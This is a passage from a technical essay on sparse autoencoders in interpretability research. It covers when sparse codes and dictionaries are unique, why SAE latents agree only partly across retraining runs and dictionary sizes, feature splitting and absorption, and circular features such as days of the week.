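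A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty to favor one dictionary over the other. If *k* is 2, both dictionaries reconstruct (1, 1) without error, so both have zero loss. If *k* is 1, only the conjunction dictionary does. The experimenter's choice of *k* can thus determine the number of parts, as can the choice of dictionary size. A criterion that also penalized the length of the dictionary's description might favor attributes where the L1 penalty favors conjunctions. None of these criteria depends on whether later layers respond to red and square separately.

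### When a sparse code is unique

Work on sparse codes usually begins with a fixed dictionary of directions. If the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, every activation has infinitely many codes, and mathematicians ask when only one of them is sparse.

One answer uses the *spark* of the dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Directions are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero, with at least one weight not zero. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give the condition for uniqueness:

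number of active latents < spark / 2

A code with fewer active latents than half the spark is the sparsest code that produces its activation. If two different codes produce the same activation, their difference decodes to zero, so it must have at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. The two codes together must therefore have at least that many active latents. If one has fewer than half the spark, the other must have more than half.

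Suppose a dictionary contains "red", "square" and "red square". No two of these directions are parallel, but the three are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. Only the code with one active latent meets the uniqueness condition, so it is the sparsest. If the dictionary contains only "red" and "square", the code with two active latents is the only possible one. The same activation therefore has a different unique sparsest code in each dictionary.

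In *n* dimensions the spark can be at most *n* + 1, and randomly chosen directions reach this maximum with probability 1. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, so with a dictionary that reaches the maximum, codes with up to 384 active latents would be unique. But the spark is very hard to compute for a large dictionary, and it guarantees uniqueness only for exact reconstructions. Two directions a hundredth of a degree apart are linearly independent, but a tiny reconstruction error could cause one to be mistaken for the other.

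*Mutual coherence*, written *μ*, is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, ignoring the sign. If a weighted sum of *p* directions is zero, the others must cancel the direction with the largest weight, and each can cancel at most a fraction *μ* of it. So (*p* − 1)*μ* must be at least 1, which means that the spark is at least 1 + 1/*μ*. A code with *k* active latents is therefore unique if

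*k* < ½(1 + 1/*μ*)

Bruckstein and colleagues add that when a dictionary has low coherence and an activation has a sufficiently sparse code, the code with the smallest L1 norm is also the sparsest. This is the main mathematical justification for penalizing the L1 norm instead of the number of active latents.

However, the condition is far too strict for most SAEs. With 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that *μ* is at least 0.033, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for at most 15 active latents. For random directions, *μ* would be about 0.19, and the limit would be three. Nelson and colleagues used dictionaries of this size with 40 active latents. Their codes could still have been unique, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

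The *restricted isometry property* also deals with reconstruction error. It requires the decoder to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code *z*:

(1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖²

Here *D* is the matrix of dictionary directions, and double bars mean length. Two codes with *k* active latents each can differ in up to 2*k* entries, so the property has to hold for every *z* with up to 2*k* non-zero entries. If *δ* is less than 1, two different codes cannot produce the same activation. If both codes reconstruct an activation to within a distance *ε*, they can differ by at most 2*ε*/√(1 − *δ*). For example, two latents whose directions overlap by 0.9 have a *δ* of 0.9, so two codes that each reconstruct the activation with an error of 0.01 could differ by about 0.06.

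Checking the property directly is hopeless. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80, and each would need its own test.

### When the dictionary is unique

An SAE learns its dictionary along with the codes, so a different dictionary might fit the same activations equally well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) adapted a theorem that rules this out in ideal conditions. If two dictionaries each have a spark above 2*k* and exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations with *k* active latents, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale.

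Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. The TopK SAEs had an advantage because they were given the true number of directions and the number active at a time.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, extended this kind of result to noisy data and found that the error in the recovered dictionary is at most proportional to the noise. Their theorem requires many activations for each combination of latents it relies on, and their values must vary enough to be linearly independent. A thousand red squares that all produce (1, 1) would not meet this requirement. If redness and squareness varied separately, the activations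 would spread over a plane, and one conjunction latent could not reconstruct them all.

The theorem also needs a limit on the dictionary's size, because otherwise a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation would fit perfectly. A proof that one dictionary is unique among those with 20 latents therefore doesn't rule out a dictionary of 100 conjunctions. The guarantee holds only for the size and sparsity level that the experimenter chooses.

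The amount of data needed is another obstacle. By Garfinkle and Hillar's general formula, 17,936 well-chosen activations are enough for a problem the size of Song and colleagues' artificial one, which used 50,000. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, the formula gives about 10¹⁰². Far fewer might be enough, but the minimum number is an open problem.

### A stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined

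Researchers often compare two training runs by their dictionaries alone, but a unique dictionary doesn't guarantee unique codes. In an example from Garfinkle and Hillar, the dictionary has five perpendicular directions, *e*₁ to *e*₅, and a sixth, *v*, equal to *e*₁ + *e*₃ + *e*₅. If the six directions are arranged in a circle and the data combine only neighbours, the data can determine the whole dictionary. Yet the activation *e*₃ + *e*₅ also equals *v* − *e*₁, so it has two codes with two active latents each.

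Nelson and colleagues proved more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs activations equally accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. In their simplest construction, the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Both codes have two active latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, so a TopK loss is the same for both. Two training runs could therefore learn this dictionary perfectly but produce encoders that activate different latents on the same input.

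This result shows that a problematic dictionary can be constructed, but it doesn't establish that trained SAEs learn such dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues therefore looked for a condition they could measure in a trained SAE. Their *approximate* restricted isometry property tests only the sets of latents formed by combining the active latents of two codes that actually occur, rather than every possible set.

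They then proved that two SAEs that satisfy this property and have small enough reconstruction errors must have nearly the same dictionaries and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the errors do. The proof also requires varied data. For each latent, there must be two codes that have only that latent in common, and no two latents may always occur together. The values within each combination of latents must also vary in every direction. When the team translated the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, they found that their original version of the last assumption was too weak and replaced it.

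With 40 active latents and activations of length 1, the formula permits a reconstruction error of less than 0.007, even when *δ* is zero. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, or a typical error of about 0.38. The theorem therefore does not apply to these SAEs, although their codes might still agree for other reasons.

To make the codes more stable, Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to the TopK design. AbsTopK keeps the *k* readings with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a loss term that pushes the dictionary towards the approximate isometry property. iSAE-ME adds an encoder that refines its code in five steps.

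Each version was trained several times from different random starting points, and the latents were matched between each pair of runs. In the table, overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The artificial data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. DINOv2 is an image model.

| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Overlap, DINOv2 | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
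|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the modifications almost eliminated the disagreement. The encoder had caused much of the disagreement. When the team replaced the AbsTopK encoder with a stronger search method and kept the same dictionaries, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914.

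On real activations, two standard TopK runs shared roughly 23 of the 40 active latents for a typical activation (an overlap of 0.398), although their dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.813. AbsTopK raised the number of shared latents to about 31. Adding the isometry term lowered the overlap on Pythia-160M but raised it on DINOv2. The five-step encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions on both models and the least stable codes.

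Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining disagreement comes from difficulties in training, though the SAEs may also be too small. Or the activations may not be sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions. If some features fill a curve or a subspace, for instance, many sets of directions might approximate them about equally well.

### Putting the dictionary in order

The order of a dictionary's latents is irrelevant to individuation, because reordering them doesn't change the number of vehicles the dictionary implies. But training an SAE to learn its latents in a particular order also rules out some rival dictionaries. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* by repeatedly picking a random number ℓ and reconstructing the activations from only the first ℓ latents. Early latents are used in most of these reconstructions,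 so the loss is lowest when they account for as much of the data as possible. An earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, uses only a few cut-off points and doesn't fix the order of the latents between them.

Wang and colleagues present a proof that this loss recovers the true dictionary, ordered from the most frequent feature to the least, if the spark is more than twice the number of active features and no values are negative. The claim about order needs a further assumption because the loss depends on squared error, so a rare feature with large values can belong before a common one with small values. Frequency gives the right order if the features have similar strengths, as they did in the team's artificial data.

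Those data had 100 true directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. The ordered SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.814, compared with 0.479 for ordinary TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2 2B, a larger language model, different runs of the ordered SAEs put their latents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. But the latents' directions agreed less across runs overall than those of Matryoshka SAEs, because agreement fell sharply among the later latents.

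### Agreement between runs and recovery of the network's features

If a network has one correct set of features, a method that reliably finds it must give the same answer each time. Nelson and colleagues make a similar point, noting that two SAEs with different candidate mechanisms cannot both be right. Agreement between runs does not prove that the answer is correct, however, because every run has the same loss and restrictions, and these can produce the same mistake each time.

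In the red square example, with an L1 penalty and enough latents, every well-trained SAE would represent (1, 1) with one latent, even if the network's later layers read red and square separately. The runs would agree perfectly but miss both features. Similarly, Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "dog" latent that is active for every dog and a "labrador" latent that is active only for labradors. The proof depends on the loss, so it holds even if the network has both features. Dorrell then tested this kind of condition on about 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among some 14 million pairs on text like its training data. Because the loss rules out such pairs in an optimal dictionary, their absence is not evidence that GPT-2 lacks hierarchical features.

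Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs closely tracked recovery of the true directions, but this was on artificial data where the SAE had the right number of latents. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, also on artificial data, the more consistent of two methods was less accurate. Ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.572 to one another and 0.479 to the true directions, while one type of Matryoshka SAE had similarities of 0.538 and 0.502.

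Two SAEs can also match because they started from the same weights. When Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on different datasets from the same random starting point, the order of the latents matched almost perfectly. They suspect this is partly because training barely moved the later latents. Latents that barely change in either run will still match, but they carry little information about the language model.

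Tests of usefulness may not identify the right dictionary either. Nelson and colleagues measured how well each of their four SAEs picked out known concepts in Pythia-160M. The accuracies ranged only from 0.906 to 0.909, although the overlap between runs ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. Researchers could test the red square more directly by changing the activation along the red direction and checking whether later components that respond to red circles react the same way when the shape is a square. If they do, that is evidence the network uses red as a separate part, even if every SAE has a single latent for red squares.

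## What changes when a dictionary is retrained or enlarged

Retraining or enlarging an SAE leaves the language model unchanged, so any latents that correspond to the model's own vehicles should reappear. Researchers have tested this by varying the size of the dictionary and the seed that determines the SAE's random starting weights.

### Two runs that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the seed differed. The order of latents within each SAE is arbitrary, so they paired latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent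 as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

Two dictionaries trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them by this rule, or about 39,000. Either dictionary alone suggests about 131,000 candidate vehicles, but together they contain about 223,000 different latents.

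Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, and the two shared 42% of their latents. They then trained seven more on that layer. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many of the unmatched latents also had a clear interpretation. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model that saw only this description could predict with 87% accuracy whether the latent would be active on a given text. The latent's similarity to its closest counterpart in the other run was only 0.10.

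Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition of activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. The low overlap is good evidence that a single run is incomplete, but weaker evidence that no complete list exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima in the SAE's loss, and runs that stop at different optima could each have found a different part of one correct list.

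### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 to find out which latents recur. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries.

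This average combines many latents that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Gerasimov and colleagues classed about half the latents as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8 to 10% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

To compare how much each group contributes, they then set randomly chosen latents to zero, measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and put that reconstruction back into GPT-2 to see how well the model still predicted the next token. Stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and the predictions far more.

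Unstable latents often activate on spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable latents more often activate on phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents.

Individual unstable latents rarely recur across runs, but the region they occupy does. The subspace spanned by a set of directions contains every weighted sum of them, so two directions that aren't parallel span a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main axes of the subspace spanned by the unstable latents in one run. These axes accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for those of the original run. Different runs therefore seem to divide much the same region in different ways.

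An experiment with artificial data showed how this can happen. The data had 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, and 20 of those directions lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 directions in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, but they occupied a similar subspace from run to run.

The subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that equal-sized samples of latents effectively spread over 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (about 450 to 500) for unstable latents, and about 80% for stable ones. A randomly chosen subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some of the overlap between runs would occur by chance. The team cautions that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

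The stable half of the dictionary contains the same candidate vehicles whichever seed the researcher picks. The unstable latents recur only as a group, so the number of them in one run is a poor guide to the number of vehicles. The dimension of their shared subspace is also a poor guide, because the artificial plane had two dimensions but contained 20 true features. The runs gave different results for those features even though their number was definite.

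With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The team also built a new dictionary from latents that recurred across many runs. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but some of its latents became less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

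As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable latents disappeared. The loss was the same for both networks, so the agreement between runs on the real GPT-2 must depend on something that GPT-2 learned, and not only on the loss. The loss could still distort what the SAEs find in GPT-2.

### Why one study found 30% and the other 75%

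An average reappearance rate of 0.75 means a typical second run contains 75% of the first run's latents. The 30% reported for Llama measures the same kind of quantity, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
| Latents per dictionary | about 131,000 | 16,384 |
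| What must match | Encoder and decoder directions | Decoder direction only |
| Latents shared with a typical second run | 30% | 75% |

Gerasimov and colleagues also allowed several latents to match the same partner, while Paulo and Belrose required one-to-one pairs. Both teams tried the alternative and got nearly the same result, so this difference matters little. Requiring encoder directions to match may matter more, since it excludes latents whose decoder direction recurs but whose encoder direction does not.

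The effect of dictionary size is less clear. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found no uniform trend when they increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536. The unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Nobody has varied the settings that differ between the two experiments one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the gap each one explains.

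Stability also depends on the type of SAE. On the same GPT-2 layer, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of latents were unstable and 81% were stable in SAEs with an L1 penalty. But these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE improved the reconstruction but made the dictionary less stable. The 30% and 75% figures therefore each measure agreement under a particular method and matching rule, and are not estimates of the proportion of latents that are real vehicles.

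### What a match establishes

Two directions can be 45 degrees apart and still count as the same latent, so a match might be a coincidence. Coincidental matches would be most likely where a dictionary has many directions close together, because a latent there could match a neighbour of its true counterpart. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-70M with dictionaries of 8,192 latents. They measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

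They found that latents in crowded regions were more stable across runs than isolated ones. Given one stable and one unstable latent, choosing the more crowded one identifies the stable latent about 82% of the time, while choosing the more frequently active one works 61% of the time. They had expected isolated latents to be the most stable, because every run should need a latent there, while a crowded region could be divided in many ways.

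Coincidental matches don't seem to explain this result. Lim and colleagues compared the activity of matched latents on the same text and found a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, where coincidences should have been most common. Latents that recur therefore usually have one particular counterpart, rather than matching any convenient direction nearby. This is compatible with the finding about shared subspaces, which concerns latents that have no match.

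Stability still depends heavily on the experimenter's settings. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, 64% of the dictionary matched in all three runs with 64 active latents, but only 3.4% did with 256. Most latents in the 256 setting were never active, but even among those active often enough to study, only about 16% were stable.

Latents that are active on the same text may still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a further test: remove the contribution of each of two matched latents and compare the effects on the network's output. In the image model DINOv2, a larger share of matched pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6. Passing this test is better evidence for a shared vehicle than being active on the same inputs, because it concerns what the network does with the state.

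### Retraining with more data

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may come from insufficient training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule, but also recorded how often matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave a latent the same partner, however low the similarity. The table gives their results for Gemma-2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across a batch of activations.

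| Activations used | Same partner, L1 penalty | Strict match, L1 penalty | Same partner, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction quality hardly changed, and with 25 or 50 million activations it was already very close to the reference SAE's. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct a layer about equally well while sharing less than a third of their latents, so good reconstruction does not establish that an SAE has found the network's vehicles.

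Most latents had an identifiable partner long before the directions agreed closely. This might mean that the dictionaries were approaching the same solution, but some of the matches may come from a shared starting point. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated random weights.

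Their other measures of quality mostly changed little or irregularly as the data increased. Two of these, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, should carry little weight. Both measure the effects of removing chosen latents. Chanin audited the same suite of tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found these two too unreliable at their standard settings to evaluate SAEs.

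### Consistency as a research goal

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs and try to increase it. If a latent does not appear in the next run, other researchers cannot replicate a finding about it, and they have to start interpreting the dictionary again. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it by changing particular latents also rely on those latents being well defined.

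Fairly high agreement between runs is possible. On Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, matched latents in different TopK runs had an average similarity of about 0.80. The settings were chosen to maximize agreement, so this figure shows what tuning can achieve, not what to expect from an arbitrary SAE. The average was 0.96 for the most common latents and 0.51 for the rarest, which were active on at most about two tokens per million. A count restricted to common features would therefore be much more reproducible than one that includes rare features.

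In Song and colleagues' experiments, TopK SAEs agreed more than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Different measures may explain some of the conflict. Song and colleagues averaged the similarity of all matched pairs instead of counting those above a threshold, and report that rarely active latents lowered the average for the L1 SAEs.

One objection to their position is that an SAE may give only a useful decomposition, with no unique set of features to agree on. They reply that a useful decomposition is more valuable if its parts are stable. Another objection is that exploratory research can proceed without such stability. They accept this for early exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety need a measured standard. Other critics consider larger circuits more important than individual features. They answer that a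 circuit is hard to verify if its parts change from run to run.

Their experiments with artificial data also show that runs can disagree even when the number of features is definite. They trained SAEs with 160 latents on data generated from 80 true directions. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but the dictionaries had a similarity of only 0.77 to one another. The second figure is lower because it includes the surplus latents, which different runs used differently, whereas the first covers only one latent per true direction. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, the similarity between runs was 0.60. Runs can therefore disagree because the dictionary is too large or too small, and nobody knows the right size for a language model.

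### Latents that appear only in larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of dictionary size using eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They asked whether any of these dictionaries could be *canonical*, meaning that its latents are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler ones).

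To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method called stitching. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked, and the team calls it novel. If the error increases, the stitched dictionary now represents the same thing twice, so the added latent should replace one or more similar latents. The team calls this a reconstruction latent. There are too many combinations to test individually, so they classified a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

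By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and a count based on it would have been too low.

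Dictionary size had much less effect on the number of latents active at once. The largest dictionary had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but the average number active on an input token rose only from 35 to 44. In the terms of Fodor's theory, dictionary size changed the inventory of types far more than the number of tokens of those types occurring together. The number active also depends on the weight of the sparsity penalty, which was the same for all eight SAEs, so the small change doesn't show that this number is a fact about GPT-2.

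### Feature splitting and composition

Some latents in a larger dictionary are more specific versions of a single latent in a smaller one. Researchers call this feature splitting. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, cited by Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, one active on letters within base64, one on digits and one on encoded text. The number of candidate vehicles for base64 therefore depends on the dictionary's size.

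This need not be a conflict, because the three latents could be subdivisions of the first. But Leask and colleagues found other latents in larger dictionaries that resembled *several* latents in a smaller one, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them. As with the red square, an L1 penalty favours such combinations. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore both divide and merge latents, so the larger dictionary is not simply a finer version of the smaller one.

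A lower loss does not show that the new divisions belong to the network either. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data for which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary of two. The random directions lower the loss by giving the SAE more ways to approximate each activation with little total activity, not by capturing 998 more features.

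### Absorption

Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general property is inactive on some inputs that have the property, because a more specific latent represents the property instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example in an SAE trained on Gemma-2 2B. One latent was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate latent for "short" was active instead.

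The direction of the "short" latent included a small component of the direction that a probe had found for "starts with S". This component was about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The information about the letter was therefore affecting the model's output, even though the general latent, which seemed to represent it, was inactive.

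They reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE gave each its own latent. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only with another (the general one), the general feature's latent became inactive whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent had a direction that combined both. This uses one fewer active latent with no increase in reconstruction error. Dorrell's result about "dog" and "labrador" latents reflects the same advantage of using fewer active latents.

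Absorption affects the count for a single activation as well as the inventory. On the word "short", only one latent in the dictionary is active, but the network may have two states that it can use separately. So an inactive "starts with S" latent is poor evidence that no state with that content has occurred.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. If a smaller dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, it may merge features that tend to occur together, a problem called hedging. Absorption probably isn't the main reason that runs with different seeds disagree. Paulo and Belrose point out that it becomes more common with longer training and fewer active latents, both of which increase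 the overlap between seeds.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE treated each of 49,152 latent directions as an activation and rewrote it as a sum of entries from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using four on average. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E.

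Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model chose the correct description of that latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. This supports the view that larger dictionaries contain combinations of what smaller dictionaries represent separately.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, however, so the decompositions were far from complete. It also has its own sparsity requirement and dictionary size, and there is no reason to treat its parts as more fundamental than the first SAE's latents. The Einstein direction could resemble the German direction because the two subjects often occur together, even if no later layer extracts "German" from it. The experiment shows that a researcher can divide the latent into meaningful parts,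 but Fodor's account of complex thoughts also requires those parts to work as separate constituents in the network's processing.

### Whether enlargement converges

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task, because they found no size that gives a canonical set. A canonical set might still emerge if the dictionary stopped changing beyond a certain size. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, Dorrell shows that new latents can no longer reduce the loss once the reconstruction error of every activation is shorter than *λ*, the weight of the penalty. Splitting therefore stops at some size, but that size depends on the experimenter's choice of *λ* as well as on the network.

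*ELROND* (2026) reports results for six TopK SAEs trained on the same 50,000 vectors from an image-generating diffusion model. Their dictionaries ranged from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, always with 32 active at a time. The number of latents used at least once rose only from 1,497 to 9,228, so most of the extra latents were never used. But each doubling of the dictionary still increased the number in use by 41 to 49%, with no sign of levelling off.

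*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) presents evidence for convergence. It proposes that language models have atomic features and that SAEs recover the most prevalent ones first, adding rarer ones as the dictionary grows. If so, many features in a small dictionary should appear in every larger one, and dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Sufficiently large dictionaries should also contain both a general feature and its more specific versions. All three predictions held for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents trained on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors.

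If this holds more widely, enlarging a dictionary would add to the inventory without replacing what was already there. A small dictionary would give a lower limit on the number of vehicles, and its common latents would be the best candidates for vehicles that don't depend on the chosen size. The results are compatible with some splitting, since the first prediction concerns many features, not all. They are also compatible with absorption. The general latent for words that begin with S kept its direction in the dictionary even though it was inactive on "short", so two dictionaries can contain the same direction and still differ in when they show the corresponding state as occurring.

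## Features that fill a curve or a subspace

A feature with a single direction can vary only in strength. This suits a feature like "mentions a dog", which may be absent, faint or prominent. It doesn't suit the days of the week, because Wednesday is not a stronger version of Tuesday. The week also repeats, so a circle can place every day beside both of its neighbours, which a straight line can't do. If a network stores the days on a circle, an SAE still has to describe them as sums of directions, which it can do in many ways.

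### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues looked for features with several dimensions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place might vary independently, and two breeds of dog might never occur together. A circle can't be split in either way. A point at angle *θ* on a circle of radius 1 has the coordinates (cos *θ*, sin *θ*). These depend on each other, because the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1, and they occur together, because both are nonzero at almost every point.

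The team sorted the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters with similar directions, then reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. One cluster produced a circle with the days of the week in order. Two others produced ordered circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. All three clusters ranked in the top 30 for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

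A network might contain a circle of days without using it, so the team tested models on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The team then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. GPT-2 answered 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, although it also has a circle of days.

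Mistral's activations for the seven days usually sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. But "very early on Monday" produced a point shifted towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" produced one shifted towards Tuesday. The network can therefore represent a time between two days, which it could not do with seven separate labels.

### Tiling a curve with latents

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1-penalized SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs tiled the circle, with each latent active on one arc. The loss on the same circle fell slightly as the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24.

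The arithmetic of the red square explains why. Suppose that *n* latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1. A point in line with a latent can be reconstructed with a total activity of 1. A point halfway between two latents needs both, and their total activity is

1/cos(180°/*n*)

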